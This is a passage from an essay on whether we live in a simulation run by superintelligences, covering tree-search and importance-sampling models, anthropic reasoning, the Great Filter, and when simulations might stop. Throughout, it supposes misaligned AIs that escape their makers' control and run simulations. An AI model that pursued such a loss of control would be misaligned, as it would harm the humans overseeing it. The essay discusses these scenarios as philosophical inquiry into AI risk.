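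The computation required does seem small. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, simulating the brains of 8 billion people for 20 years takes about 5 × 10³³ operations. Bostrom's planet-sized computer, at 10⁴² operations per second, could run about 200 million such simulations every second, not counting the computation needed to simulate people's surroundings.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), Brian Tomasik guesses that superintelligences use about a millionth of their computing power to simulate whole planets whose inhabitants are about to colonise space. His estimate assumes that a ten-thousandth goes to simulating the past and a hundredth of that to this period, which he thinks would interest simulators because it strongly affects later events. He admits that the true share could be close to 100% or below 10⁻¹⁵.

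A planet-sized computer could run about six billion transition simulations over a billion years using only 10⁻¹⁵ of its capacity. Competition for resources is therefore unlikely to make these simulations rare if superintelligences have any regular use for them. Lermen's objection is much stronger if methods that need less computation work well enough that superintelligences have no such use.

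## Whether such simulations would place most people where we are

A superintelligence could run billions of simulations of other civilisations without putting many people in our position. It might simulate every century equally often, or use models that contain no conscious people. Tallinn described a way of searching for other superintelligences that would concentrate simulated people in the last years before superintelligence, even if the simulator had no special interest in those years.

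### Tallinn's tree search

Programmers call the method a tree search. The simulator runs one history until it produces a superintelligence. It then goes back one step, changes something and reruns that step to get a slightly different superintelligence. Next it goes back two steps, and so on. Tallinn compared this to making a film of the universe, then redrawing the last frame, then the last two. Histories with a common past share one simulation of it, so the final years exist in a great many versions but the distant past in only one.

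Suppose a simulation has one version of history in its first year and the number doubles each year, reaching 2¹⁹, or 524,288, in the twentieth. Each of those versions ends in a different superintelligence. The whole tree contains about 1.05 million years of simulated history, or roughly two years per superintelligence, whereas separate runs would need 20 years each. The difference is much larger if every history also needs 10,000 years of earlier civilisation. The tree simulates those years only once, so it needs about 5,000 times less computation than separate runs, assuming every simulated year takes the same amount.

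If the number of versions grows by a factor of b each year, and the tree is long, the simulated moments divide up as follows:

share of moments in the final year = 1 − 1/b

share of moments t or more years before the end = 1/bᵗ

When b is 2, half of all moments fall in the final year, and only one in 1,024 lies ten or more years before the end. (This treats the population as constant, which is close enough over a few decades.)

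### Are we too far from the end?

An admirer of Tallinn's talk saw a problem with these figures. A perfectly efficient search would share as much of the past as possible and branch at the last moment, so nearly everyone would live a fraction of a second before superintelligence, whereas we seem to be years or decades away from it. In a tree that doubled every second, the share of moments an hour or more before the end would be 1/2³⁶⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

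Simulations that branch one second before engineers switch on an AI would produce almost nothing new, because a change that late can hardly affect the AI's goals. A simulator looking for a variety of superintelligences has to start far enough back for a different decision to change what people build, perhaps by putting another company in the lead or another government in office. How far back is a guess, but it is more likely to be years than seconds.

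| Versions double every | Growth per year | Moments 1 or more years before the end | 10 or more years | 30 or more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| year | 100% | 50% | 0.1% | one in a billion |
| 2.3 years | 35% | 74% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 10 years | 7% | 93% | 50% | 13% |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 98% | 79% | 50% |

Someone who expects superintelligence in ten years, and who regards any probability below 5% as a suspicious coincidence, can therefore accept growth in the number of versions of up to about 35% a year. In trees that grow more slowly, nearly everyone is still near the end. If the number of versions doubles every decade, 99.9% of moments fall in the last century, and a tree that began to branch in the 1830s would have about a million versions of the 2030s.

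The objection has also weakened since 2012. With yearly doubling, being 20 years from the end would be a one in a million coincidence, but being one year from it would be no coincidence.

The same critic wondered how much computing power superintelligences would use to simulate people like us, since they are presumably more interested in one another. If Tallinn's simulator ran each finished superintelligence for a long conversation, most simulated moments would belong to superintelligences. It would then again be surprising to be human, for someone who includes superintelligences in the reference class. The comparison between simulated and original people at the transition would not change, because it depends only on how many of each there are.

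### Armstrong's five worlds

Armstrong pointed out that we know what stage our civilisation has reached, and are uncertain only about whether there are more stages to come. So if we live in such a tree, the fact that most of its people are in the last stage does not imply that we probably are. He compared five possible worlds, the first of which has eight civilisations at our stage. The other numbers below assume that his trees start from one civilisation and double at each stage, and that the worlds without branching have four stages.

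| World | Civilisations at our stage | Civilisations at all stages |
|---|---|---|
| W1: a tree, and we are in the last stage | 8 | 15 |
| W2: the same tree with one more stage after ours | 8 | 31 |
| W3: a tree like W2, but only as large in total as W1 | 4 | 15 |
| W4: separate histories without branching, as many at our stage as in W1 | 8 | 32 |
| W5: separate histories without branching, as large in total as W1 | about 4 | 15 |

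SIA favours worlds with more people in our situation. It therefore counts against W3 and W5 but does not change the relative probabilities of W1, W2 and W4. If each world starts at 20%, W1 and W2 end up with the same probability, about 25%. The large number of people in the final stage of W1 gives us no reason to think that ours is the final stage.

SSA with everyone in the reference class does give a reason, because 8 of the 15 civilisations in W1 are at our stage and only 8 of the 31 in W2. If trees double every year, SSA would favour a tree that ends this year over one that ends in ten years by a factor of about a thousand. This is the Doomsday argument with superintelligence in place of extinction, and it has the same faults.

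A believer in SIA who wants to favour W1 has to do it with the prior. Armstrong suggested treating the shape of a world and its total population as independent, and making larger populations less probable. This makes W2 and W4 less probable because they are large, while SIA still counts against W3 and W5. If the prior is inversely proportional to total population, W1 becomes the most probable world, at about 34%. But this is exactly the answer SSA gives when the five worlds start out equally probable, so the prior brings back what SIA was supposed to avoid. Penalising size more heavily cannot raise W1 far above a half, because W3 and W5 are just as small and have half as many civilisations at our stage.

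Even this prior isn't enough. Armstrong noted that superintelligences might simulate only the people near the end and use general statistics for everything earlier. Such a world would have a small total population and many people at our stage, so it would do better than W1 on both counts unless we considered it very improbable to begin with. He thought that assumption was reasonable, but also necessary. It is necessary only for defending the tree. Someone who just wants to know whether we live in a transition simulation doesn't need to assume this world is improbable, because it would be full of such simulations.

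SIA gives more weight to a superintelligence that simulates only humans than to one that also simulates aliens, because aliens use up computing power without adding anyone in our situation. Armstrong's extreme case, much like Carlsmith's, is a superintelligence that repeatedly simulates only you. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could run 10²⁷ copies of you at once if a brain needs 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the tree contains a million people in exactly your situation, SIA multiplies the odds of this superintelligence over the tree by 10²¹. You would still favour the tree only if you had thought the superintelligence more than 10²¹ times less likely beforehand. Most people would call it absurdly unlikely, but nobody knows how to work out whether that means one in 10¹⁵ or one in 10³⁰.

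### Importance sampling

Tallinn's tree could branch at the same rate everywhere, but a simulator with limited computing power would do better to branch more often where small changes lead to different outcomes. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The poker program described earlier does this when it replays the deals with the most variable results.

If all starting points are equally common and each run takes the same amount of computation, the standard rule is that the number of runs from each starting point should be proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome. For an outcome with probability p, that is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for an even chance, about 0.1 for a 1% chance and about 0.03 for a 0.1% chance. A civilisation with an even chance of building a misaligned AI would therefore get about five times as many runs as one with a 1% chance, and about sixteen times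 as many as one with a 0.1% chance.

The simulator then has to correct for having chosen an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that one history in ten is volatile and the rest are calm, and that the simulator devotes half of its runs to volatile ones. To get correct averages, it should count each volatile run as 0.2 of a run and each calm run as 1.8 runs. But this weighting doesn't change how many people live in each kind of history. Half of the simulated people live in volatile histories, although only a tenth of the original people do.

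*Introducing LIMBO*, a satirical 2026 post in the voice of a fictional research laboratory, describes how this would seem to a language model training to play poker. Most real hands end in a quick fold, but the model would repeatedly find itself holding strong cards against an opponent who keeps raising.

If simulators treat history in this way, we should see important matters depend on coincidences. The commenter on *Our Reality* who raised the idea expected many events that could easily have gone either way, more of them in important matters than in trivial ones. When a bullet missed Donald Trump by half an inch, the same person had joked about living in an importance-sampled simulation. *Introducing LIMBO* adds that people should often see a great question about to be settled but rarely see it settled, because something keeps reopening it. One of its examples is Hurricane Helene, which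 closed the Appalachian mines that supply most of the world's high-purity quartz, which chipmakers need.

### Could anyone test it?

Anyone can find strange events in hindsight, so a serious test would need predictions made in advance. *Introducing LIMBO*, a joke post, describes a laboratory betting on unlikely events that would increase uncertainty. The laboratory makes a lot of money, then loses 83% of its capital because of a clause in a betting contract. Bets of this kind would work as a test in principle.

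Suppose 1,000 simulated histories reach a day on which some event has a 5% chance of making the outcome of the race to build AI much harder to predict. The event happens in 50 of them. Because of that uncertainty, the simulator continues each of those 50 in a hundred different ways, and each of the other 950 in only one. This produces 5,000 later histories in which the event happened and 950 in which it didn't. In the simulations, 84% of people who bet on the event remember winning, compared with 5% of original people, so the memory of winning favours simulation by a factor of about 17.

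But the forecasters may have been wrong to say 5%. If long shots came in more often than forecast on questions about AI but not on comparable questions about, say, football, that would look more like importance sampling, but it could also mean that the forecasters understand football better than AI. A gambler also has to know what the simulators are trying to find out. The fictional laboratory thinks the simulators are studying the supply of computer chips. Simulators who were more interested in how a species' instincts affect its AI would do most of their branching long before there were any chips.

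In the FAQ, Bostrom says that the simulation hypothesis is testable in the loose sense that some observations would change its probability. One would be a window popping up in front of you to announce that you live in a simulation. Another would be humanity coming close to technological maturity with no great danger in sight, which would make early extinction, one of the alternatives in his argument, less likely and being simulated more likely. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2021) rejects the common idea that running many simulations ourselves would have to raise the odds that we are in one. It could even lower them. Bostrom notes elsewhere in the FAQ that simulators could step in before a simulated civilisation used too much computing power, in which case most simulated civilisations might never run simulations of their own. A civilisation that had run a great many would then have some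 evidence that it was original.

Bostrom doubts that experiments in physics could show that we are simulated. In 2014 Beane, Davoudi and Savage suggested looking at high-energy cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid of points, as it is in some of physicists' own simulations. Bostrom replies that physicists already use techniques that remove such signs, and that superintelligent simulators could falsify the readings anyway. He also agrees with Greene that we shouldn't run a test that could succeed. If we proved that we were simulated, our history would stop resembling an original one, and simulators who were studying original histories might shut the simulation down. Philosophical arguments don't carry this risk, because people in original histories come up with them too.

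### Why is the world so detailed?

Our world seems far more detailed than a simulator would need to find out what kind of AI we build. A commenter on *Our Reality* considered this the best evidence against the idea that we are simulated. Simulators have limited resources, so they might run a few detailed simulations and a great many simple ones. We should then expect to live in the simplest world that can contain minds and isn't obviously fake. The commenter had in mind something like Greg Egan's story *Crystal Nights*, in which digital creatures evolve under a simple physics designed for the purpose.

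*Our Reality* treats the complexity of biology and quantum mechanics as evidence for its thesis, because a useful simulation has to be accurate. It also treats the simplicity of physical laws as evidence, because simple laws take little computation, even though it admits that this second point weakens the first.

Bostrom answers that a simulation needs only enough detail to convince the people inside it. Computer games already draw only what the player can see, and some generate new territory as the player explores. A superintelligence could do this far better. It would have access to every simulated brain, so it could tell where someone was about to look and fill in the view in time. If it made a mistake, it could edit the memories of whoever had noticed, or return to a saved point and run the scene again. Bostrom thinks critics such as Vazza, who argued in 2025 that astrophysics makes it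 nearly impossible that we live in a simulation, wrongly assume that the simulation has to be complete.

By Turchin and colleagues' figures, simulating every atom in the observable universe takes more than 10⁸⁰ operations per second, while simulating 8 billion brains at 10¹⁵ each takes about 10²⁵. Even if the surroundings took a million times as much computation as the brains, a simulator could run about 10⁴⁹ economical simulations with the computation needed for one complete simulation, so if we are simulated, we are almost certainly in an economical one.

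Some readers of *Our Reality* doubted that a shortcut on this scale could stay hidden. One argued that a convincing tree has to be accurate down to its molecules, since someone might examine it closely. Another reader pointed out that trees in dreams fool us with hardly any detail. The first replied that we can recognize dreams and video games by their many inconsistencies and obvious cheats, and that nobody has found anything similar in physics. Someone answered that simulators could work out missing details afterwards and alter people's memories.

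That answer is less useful than it looks because it can explain any observation. If simulators can hide every inconsistency, both simulated and original people should expect to see consistent physics, so seeing it isn't evidence for either. *Our Reality* does predict that someone at OpenAI should be less likely to notice a glitch than someone at the Against Malaria Foundation, because simulators would take more trouble to hide glitches from people whose work affects AI. Counting reports of glitches wouldn't settle this because, as Bostrom says, hallucination, faulty memory and fraud would produce such reports in any world.

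### Leaving out the experience

A simulator that leaves out atoms to save computing power has the same reason to leave out consciousness. Chatbots can already pass for human in conversation without reproducing a brain. One participant in a discussion of this point suggested that simulators would therefore compress most minds too. Bostrom's assumption that minds can run on computers concerns programs that reproduce the workings of a brain in detail. It leaves open whether an imitation that used less computing power would have any experiences.

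One argument for simulating the world in full detail is that small events can have large effects. Another forum user imagined a poor person in Ghana whose death affects the mood of a worker there who is helping to train an AI. That would slightly change the AI, which later spreads through space. On this view, a simulator has to model almost everyone on Earth.

This sensitivity may favour rough models. If a change of mood in Ghana can alter the outcome, even a very detailed simulation can't reproduce any particular distant history, because the simulator doesn't know who was in what mood. The simulator can only estimate how often each outcome occurs, and for that it might replace individual moods with random numbers of roughly the right size, much as climate scientists estimate a decade's average rainfall without predicting each day's weather.

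A superintelligence that used rough models would still need some detailed runs to check them, and those might be enough for the argument to hold. In an earlier example, superintelligences ran 1,000 simulated civilisations for every original one. Suppose 99% of these used rough models with no conscious people. Ten conscious simulated civilisations would remain for each original one, and about 91% of the people in our position would be simulated. If 99.99% used rough models, the figure would fall to about 9%. The answer depends on how often simulators need to check their models, and no one has a good estimate of that.

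Whether the simulators need conscious people must depend on what they want to learn. According to a Sentience Institute report on the risks of simulations, whether a simulation contains conscious minds matters for some purposes and not for others. To survey the goals of new AIs, simulators need people who behave realistically. Wei Dai's philosophical civilisation might need conscious people if it hoped for new ideas about consciousness, since beings without it might not find the subject puzzling.

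Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) asks why a research project would simulate a whole world rather than a small region for a short time. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that if we are simulated, we should take seriously the possibility that our simulation is small or brief. Small, brief simulations would have to be extremely common to contain most of people's experience. About 58 million simulations of a million people for one day would contain as many moments of experience as a single transition simulation of 8 billion people for 20 years. But they would use about the same computing power per moment, so a simulator that learned more from short runs could run that many.

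### Grace's argument about deceived minds

The AI researcher Katja Grace makes a more general argument in *are we so good to simulate*. People in a transition simulation are wrong about where they are, and deceiving them takes extra resources because someone has to supply a false world. Running the brain itself takes about the same resources whether or not it is in touch with the real world, so she sees no reason for a future civilisation to devote far more resources to deceived minds than to undeceived ones. She concludes that, for any apparent place in the universe, most minds that believe they are there are right, and guesses that they outnumber the deceived by at least a thousand to one.

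One of her readers replied with an example in which a trillion humans live before simulations become affordable, and their civilisation later creates 10¹⁸ digital minds. Only one in 10,000 of these minds wrongly believes that it lives in the earlier period, so almost all of them know where they are. But there are still 10¹⁴ deceived minds, compared with 10¹² original humans, so 99% of those who think they live in the earlier period are wrong. Another reader gave a similar example, with a hundred deceived civilisations for each original one, and Grace questioned whether there would be that many deceived civilisations.

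I think the replies refute the thousand-to-one guess as a claim about us. A civilisation can spend nearly all its resources on undeceived minds and still create more people who wrongly believe they live at a particular time than ever really lived then. In the example with 10¹⁶ original people, there were 10,000 of them for every simulated person, yet 98% of the people who thought they lived at the transition were simulated. With 8 billion original people at the transition, Grace's ratio would hold there only if the number of deceived people who think they live then were at most 8 million. A single complete simulation of the transition contains a thousand times that many.

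The resources needed to deceive simulated people should still affect which simulations exist. If a superintelligence wants minds to do useful work, it has no reason to give them a false twenty-first century. If it wants to know what AI a civilisation would build when left to itself, the deception is part of the experiment, since people who knew they were in a simulation might build something else. Rendering the world only where people look would greatly reduce the resources needed for that deception, provided the simulator still needs conscious people to deceive.

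## What being simulated would say about how AI transitions end

Even if we probably live in a transition simulation, it doesn't follow that AI transitions usually end badly. Someone may draw that conclusion because they think only a misaligned superintelligence would be callous enough to create us, but this confuses how AI transitions usually end in original histories with who runs the simulations and how our own simulation will end. Most original civilisations could keep control of their AI even if the few AIs that escaped ran most of the simulations. Even well-meaning simulators might stop our simulation before we found out how our transition went.

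### What follows most directly

If we are simulated, at least one civilisation lasted long enough to run simulations or to leave behind an AI that did. Early extinction therefore can't be universal.

Even if we are simulated, failing to produce simulators could still be very common among civilisations that reach our stage. Suppose 1,000 original civilisations reach it, and each one that produces simulators leads to 1,000 transition simulations. On the optimistic hypothesis, half of them produce simulators, so there are 500,000 simulated civilisations and 99.8% of people at the transition are simulated. If only one does, there are 1,000 simulated civilisations and the share is 50%. Now suppose someone learns for certain that they are simulated. Under SSA, with only people at the transition in the reference class, this roughly doubles the odds of the optimistic hypothesis, because the simulated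 share is about twice as high if it is true. Under SIA, the odds end up 500 times the prior odds, because the optimistic hypothesis implies 500 times as many simulated people.

The survivors may also be quite unlike us. Turchin and colleagues restate Bostrom's argument with only two alternatives: we are simulated, or simulators of every kind are absent or extremely rare in the universe. Human extinction would not stop aliens from simulating humans, and Earth might never have existed outside a simulation. So the existence of simulators is weak evidence that a species with our instincts can survive building superintelligence.

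### Who would run most of the simulations

Suppose that 30% of original civilisations die out before superintelligence, 20% build it and keep control, and 50% build it and lose control. The extinct ones run no simulations. Suppose also that each civilisation in control runs 10 simulations of the transition and each misaligned AI runs 100. Then for every 100 original civilisations, the 20 in control run 200 simulations and the 50 misaligned AIs run 5,000, or about 96% of the total.

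The odds that a given simulation belongs to a misaligned AI are:

(share that lose control ÷ share that keep it) × (runs per misaligned AI ÷ runs per civilisation in control)

In the example, the odds are 2.5 × 10, or 25 to 1. If the civilisations in control run 1,000 simulations each, the odds become 2.5 × 0.1, or 1 to 4, and those civilisations run 80% of simulations.

| Runs by each civilisation in control | Runs by each misaligned AI | Share of simulations run by misaligned AIs |
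|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 96% |
| 100 | 100 | 71% |
| 250 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20% |

Every row assumes the same endings for the original transitions, so the results differ only because the assumed number of runs differs. Nobody has good evidence about that number. It is also an average, so a few civilisations that run very many simulations could largely determine it. If only one in a thousand of the civilisations in control ran such simulations, but each of those ran ten million, the average would be 10,000 and civilisations in control would run nearly 98% of all simulations.

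The same problem affects the inference from being simulated to how original transitions end. Compare the reckless world in the example with a more careful one, in which 60% of civilisations keep control, 10% lose it and 30% die out as before. If civilisations in control run 10 simulations each and misaligned AIs run 100, the careful world has 1,600 simulations for every 100 original civilisations and the reckless one has 5,200. Under SIA, being simulated then favours the reckless world by about 3 to 1. If civilisations in control instead run 1,000 each, the careful world has 61,000 simulations and the reckless one 25,000, so being simulated favours the careful world by more than 2 to 1. Under SSA with the narrow reference class, being simulated is little evidence for either world in both cases, since nearly everyone at the transition is simulated in both worlds.

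### Suffering and recklessness

*Our Reality* relies partly on guesses about the number of runs, but it also argues that features of our world, including suffering, point to a misaligned simulator. Many people would think it wrong to create conscious beings who suffer and don't know that they are in a simulation, but a paperclip maximiser wouldn't care.

This can be strong evidence. In the last row of the table, misaligned AIs run only 20% of simulations. If suffering like ours occurs in all of their simulations but in only a tenth of those run by civilisations in control, then misaligned AIs run 5,000 of the 7,000 simulations with such suffering, or 71%. If it occurs in half of the simulations run by civilisations in control, misaligned AIs run only 33% of the simulations with such suffering.

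Suffering is also some evidence that we are not simulated at all, since an unsimulated history would contain it whether or not anyone approved. Turchin and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small. They argue that if benevolent AIs refuse to run simulations that contain suffering, indifferent ones will still run them, and the chance that we are simulated might fall from 99.999% to 99.9%.

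A well-meaning simulator might permit the apparent suffering in our world for several reasons. Turchin and colleagues suggest that it could switch off people's experience during intense pain and leave them with a false memory of it. A reader of *Our Reality* thought that an aligned AI could simulate in full only the people who directly affect the creation of AI, most of whom probably have good lives, and fake most of the suffering elsewhere. Wei Dai argued that real suffering might be justified if the simulation helped to avert a greater disaster, such as one caused by a moral blind spot.

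A more basic difficulty is that an aligned AI serves its makers, who may not care about us. One commenter imagined simulators who evolved in a world where creatures as intelligent as humans were as common and unimportant as mosquitoes. They might care as little about simulated humans as many people do about farmed animals. An AI that served such makers perfectly would be aligned by the usual definition and would still let us suffer. At most, suffering is evidence that the simulators care little about beings like us, or care more about something else.

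The post's other argument is that careless species can produce many more kinds of AI than wise species, which build only AIs that share their values. A simulator therefore needs more runs of careless species to get a good sample, which would explain why we find ourselves in a civilisation that is racing towards a dangerous technology.

Even if that is right, it explains which civilisations are simulated, and either kind of simulator would have the same reason to choose them. A commenter replied that any new superintelligence would want to know about the others it might meet, especially those that seize territory, and that some new superintelligences will be aligned with their makers. An aligned one planning to defend its makers would need to study careless species just as thoroughly as a misaligned one. Our recklessness is equally likely with either kind of simulator, so it is no evidence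 about which we have. The post also suggests that simulators would give extra weight to civilisations that arose early in the universe, because an early AI would come to occupy more space. That reason, too, applies equally to both kinds of simulator.

### What a chosen sample hides

Simulators who study careless civilisations more often than other kinds can weight their results to correct for it, but the people inside the simulations can't make the same correction because they don't know the weights.

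Suppose that half of careless civilisations lose control of their AI, but only 1% of careful ones do. If a tenth of original civilisations are careless, then 5.9% of original civilisations lose control. If a simulator devotes half of its runs to careless civilisations, 25.5% of its runs will end in loss of control. Someone who received a list of how every simulation ended, without the weights needed to correct for this oversampling, would overestimate the frequency among original civilisations by a factor of more than four.

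We can observe only our own civilisation, and what we can infer from it about others also depends on whether we are simulated. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 10% or 90% of original civilisations are careless, then notices that their own is careless. If they are in an original civilisation, they should now think the 90% figure nine times as likely as the 10% figure. If they are in a simulation whose creator always gives half of the runs to careless civilisations, they had an even chance of seeing a careless one under either figure, so they have learned nothing about original civilisations.

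They may still be able to judge their own prospects. If the simulator starts each run from the beginning and doesn't interfere, a careless civilisation has a 50% chance of losing control, however many such civilisations the simulator runs. A simulator that keeps returning to particular moments could distort even this figure, because the moments it chose would not be typical.

### Is the main obstacle ahead of us?

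Another argument reaches a pessimistic conclusion about civilisations like ours without involving simulations. It starts from what Hanson calls the Great Filter, whatever prevents almost all dead matter from giving rise to life that spreads through space. The space near us looks dead, so the filter must be severe. It might lie behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations at our stage almost always fail. In *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* (2010), Katja Grace argues that someone who accepts SIA should expect most of it to be ahead.

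Her example has three planets and three stages. In each possible world, only one planet reaches the last stage, which represents the small chance of spreading through space. The worlds differ in where the other two planets fail.

| Where the other planets fail | Planets at the first stage | At our stage | At the last stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
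| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between our stage and the last | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The worlds start out equally likely. Weighting them by total population gives 3:5:7. We know that we are at the middle stage, so we multiply each number by the share of that world's population at that stage, which gives 1:1:3. This raises the chance that the filter lies ahead from a third to 60%. With a million planets instead of three, the ratio would be 1:1:1,000,000.

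This is consistent with the earlier result that the doomsday argument fails under SIA. That argument compared a long future with a short one, with the same number of people at our stage in both, whereas the number of planets at our stage varies between Grace's worlds. If a great many civilisations reach our stage but few get all the way through, most of those that reach it must fail later.

*Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's summary of her thesis, reports that SSA, like SIA, tends to raise the chance of large obstacles ahead, though for a different reason and only between stages that the reference class includes. Full non-indexical conditioning, which favours worlds more likely to contain someone with exactly your experiences, also tends to raise that chance.

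*SIA wont doom you*, by a former supporter of the SIA doomsday argument, objects that the argument ignores what we know about time, such as the age of our galaxy. If other civilisations are recent, we may see none simply because they haven't had time to reach us. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* is by a critic who first doubted the argument and later decided that it works, but set simulations aside.

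Even if the argument works, misaligned AI is a poor candidate for the main obstacle. An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would be about as visible as a civilisation that spread through space. One of Grace's readers concluded that people who accept SIA should worry less about AI, relative to other dangers, than they otherwise would. The obstacle would have to be something that leaves no expanding successor, such as a war fought with engineered diseases, or an AI that kills its makers but doesn't spread through space.

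Simulations change the result because they add people at our stage to worlds where some civilisation gets past that stage. A commenter on *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* argued that most observers like us live in universes where something destroys civilisations before they can build a paperclip maximiser, since otherwise the first few maximisers would soon leave no room for new life. Someone replied that paperclip maximisers would run many simulations, and that most observers like us would then be in those.

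Suppose that in one world a million civilisations reach our stage and all of them fail. In another, only one reaches our stage, and its AI runs simulations. By the earlier estimate, one planet-sized computer could run six billion transition simulations over a billion years using a tiny fraction of its capacity. If the two worlds start out equally likely and civilisations have equal populations, then under SIA the world with the simulations is about 6,000 times as likely as the other.

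*The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (Xu and Shulman 2021) reaches a similar conclusion without endorsing SIA. The number of simulations is greatest when expanding civilisations are common enough to occupy a large share of all resources. Beyond that point, extra civilisations only divide the same resources further, so SIA does little to determine exactly how often original civilisations succeed. On this account, SIA gives no reason to think that unsimulated civilisations like ours face a severe obstacle ahead.

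In the comments on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, someone who had included simulations in a model of expanding alien civilisations agreed that SIA no longer implies doom for civilisations in general, but argued that it still implies doom for us. On their account, we are almost certainly in a simulation that won't last long, and if we are not simulated, Grace's reasoning applies again.

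### When a simulation might stop

*Our Reality* predicts that our simulation will end or reset once humans lose control to a superintelligence or do something that ensures they will never build one. It might end earlier if we guarantee that we will build only one particular kind. In each case, the simulator has learned what kind of AI we produce. One reader realised that, if so, we could be shut down even after making AI safe. Miller and Turchin, who wrote the post, have since addressed a letter to the simulator, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*.

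Turchin and colleagues expect a simulation to end shortly after superintelligence appears, mainly because of the computing power superintelligence would use. A simulator can represent a mountain roughly, but it can't easily fake the results of a long calculation. They estimate that in 2019 the Bitcoin network performed about 10²³ operations per second, roughly 1% of what it would take to simulate 8 billion brains at 10¹⁵ each. Simulating a planet-sized computer of the kind Bostrom describes would take about 10¹⁷ times as much computing power as simulating all those brains. If the computer's owner used it to run simulations, and their inhabitants did the same, the demand would keep growing.

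This is a good reason to expect a simulation to stop before its inhabitants turn planets into computers, but not as soon as they build a superintelligence. The first superintelligence would presumably run in ordinary data centres, and a simulator with enough computing power to simulate our brains could probably simulate those too for a while. It might have reason to, since Turchin and colleagues note that a simulation that stops too early would miss the most interesting data. But the new AI might be dangerous to its simulators, which would give them a reason to stop sooner. Turchin and colleagues estimate that the simulation would likely end tens to hundreds of years from now.

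What would happen to the people is even less certain. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent AI created inside a simulation might merge with its creator, while a hostile one might be switched off or punished. If the simulation exists to resurrect the dead, its inhabitants would move on to an afterlife. Preston Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, agrees that simulators might feel morally obliged to upload us to a paradise, but thinks this idea resembles speculative theology for now.

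Greene himself worries about people who start simulations of their own past. If simulated people could run their own simulations, and the people in those could run more, the process might never finish. Programmers usually terminate such a program. Simulators could instead alter the simulated world so that computers like theirs didn't work there, but then its physics would be different and they could no longer use its history to answer their questions about the real past.

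He illustrates the risk with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate millions of variations on her life. The program terminates any simulation in which Margaret decides to run it. She values running it at 1 if she is original and at −1 if she is simulated, and values not running it at 0. Suppose there are a million simulated Margarets and they all decide as the original does. If she decides to run the program, she is almost certainly one of the million, so the expected value is very close to −1 and she should not run it.

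That reasoning treats her decision as evidence about where she is. If she considers only what her decision causes, the answer is unstable. Expecting to run the program should make her more confident that she is simulated and that running it will kill her, while expecting to refuse makes running it look safer.

Greene concludes from this that if Margaret refuses to run the program for reasons that apply equally to the original Margaret, then nobody ran it and she is the original. Similarly, if advanced civilisations refuse to simulate their past because they fear termination, we are probably not simulated. He thinks even a small risk could deter them. If physicists had found a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a giant implosion, the experiments would have needed extreme rewards to go ahead.

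Turchin and colleagues reply that this argument works best if the simulators are our descendants, because a large enough universe will also contain non-human simulators who don't mind the risk. Greene considers reckless simulators too, but answers that civilisations that fail to control dangerous technologies would probably destroy themselves by other means first. His answer is weaker for superintelligences than for people. Margaret refuses to run the program because she fears death. A paperclip maximiser that cares only about paperclips in original history loses almost nothing if it turns out to be simulated and the simulation stops, so it can act as if it is original and run the program.

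All this makes it hard to infer what will happen to us from how original transitions end. In the first version of the example, with 100 original civilisations and 5,200 simulated ones, 20 of the original civilisations keep control of superintelligence. If every simulation stopped when its AI was finished, only those 20 of the 5,300 civilisations, or 0.4%, would go on to live alongside an AI they controlled, however well the simulated ones handled their transitions.

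### Reaching the far side

If most simulations stop at the transition, surviving it should make us think we are more likely to be original. In the earlier example, the odds that someone at the transition is simulated were 62.5 to 1. Suppose that 99.9% of simulations stop by the time superintelligence is running, and the rest continue just as original histories do. The odds after the transition are then 1 to 16, or a 6% chance of being simulated. If 90% of simulations stop, the chance is 86%. The dangers of the transition don't affect these figures, since they remove the same share of people from original histories as from the simulations that continue.

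Survival can be evidence even though nobody is around to notice that their simulation has stopped. Similarly, a patient who wakes up after an operation could not have noticed dying, but still has some reason to think the surgeon was competent. The calculation compares simulated survivors with original survivors, and there would be far fewer simulated survivors than there were simulated people before.

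Survival would also change who the simulators are likely to be, if there are any. A simulator that only wanted to know which AI we would build would have ended the simulation by then. Most of the simulations still running would belong to simulators with another purpose, such as studying a mature civilisation's philosophy or giving the dead a new life.

How much we could learn from surviving the transition would depend on when simulators stop their simulations. Surviving the first year after superintelligence would be weak evidence that we are not simulated, because a simulator might want to watch the new AI for a while. A thousand years of expansion through the galaxy would be much stronger evidence, because simulating it would take so much computing power. Greene places the decisive moment at the point when a civilisation starts simulations of its own past. He quotes Bostrom's remark that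 being about to switch on such simulations would be very strong evidence of being in one. The civilisation would be most confident that it was simulated just before it switched them on, and less confident once it had survived doing so.

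## Choosing whether to work on AI safety when simulated and original people decide alike

Someone who finds the earlier arguments convincing may wonder why they should work on AI safety. In the main example, a person at the transition has a 98% chance of being simulated, and the simulation may well stop once its inhabitants build a superintelligence. If it does stop, a safety researcher in it will have given up another career to protect a future that never happens.

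Tallinn's reasons to carry on as if the world were physical are that simulated people can influence the simulators' world and that some of our copies are original people. Both reasons answer this worry. If the world is deterministic and a simulation is exact, the original person does whatever the simulated one does. So if simulated people give up on the world, their original counterparts also give up, in a world that does have a future.

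Tallinn's second answer depends on simulated and original people choosing alike. The remark about Napoleon that he credits to Michael Vassar depends only on a small chance of having a great effect, since the real Napoleon does not copy the mental patients who think they are Napoleon. In the simplest case, both arguments justify safety work under exactly the same condition.

### Three theories of choice

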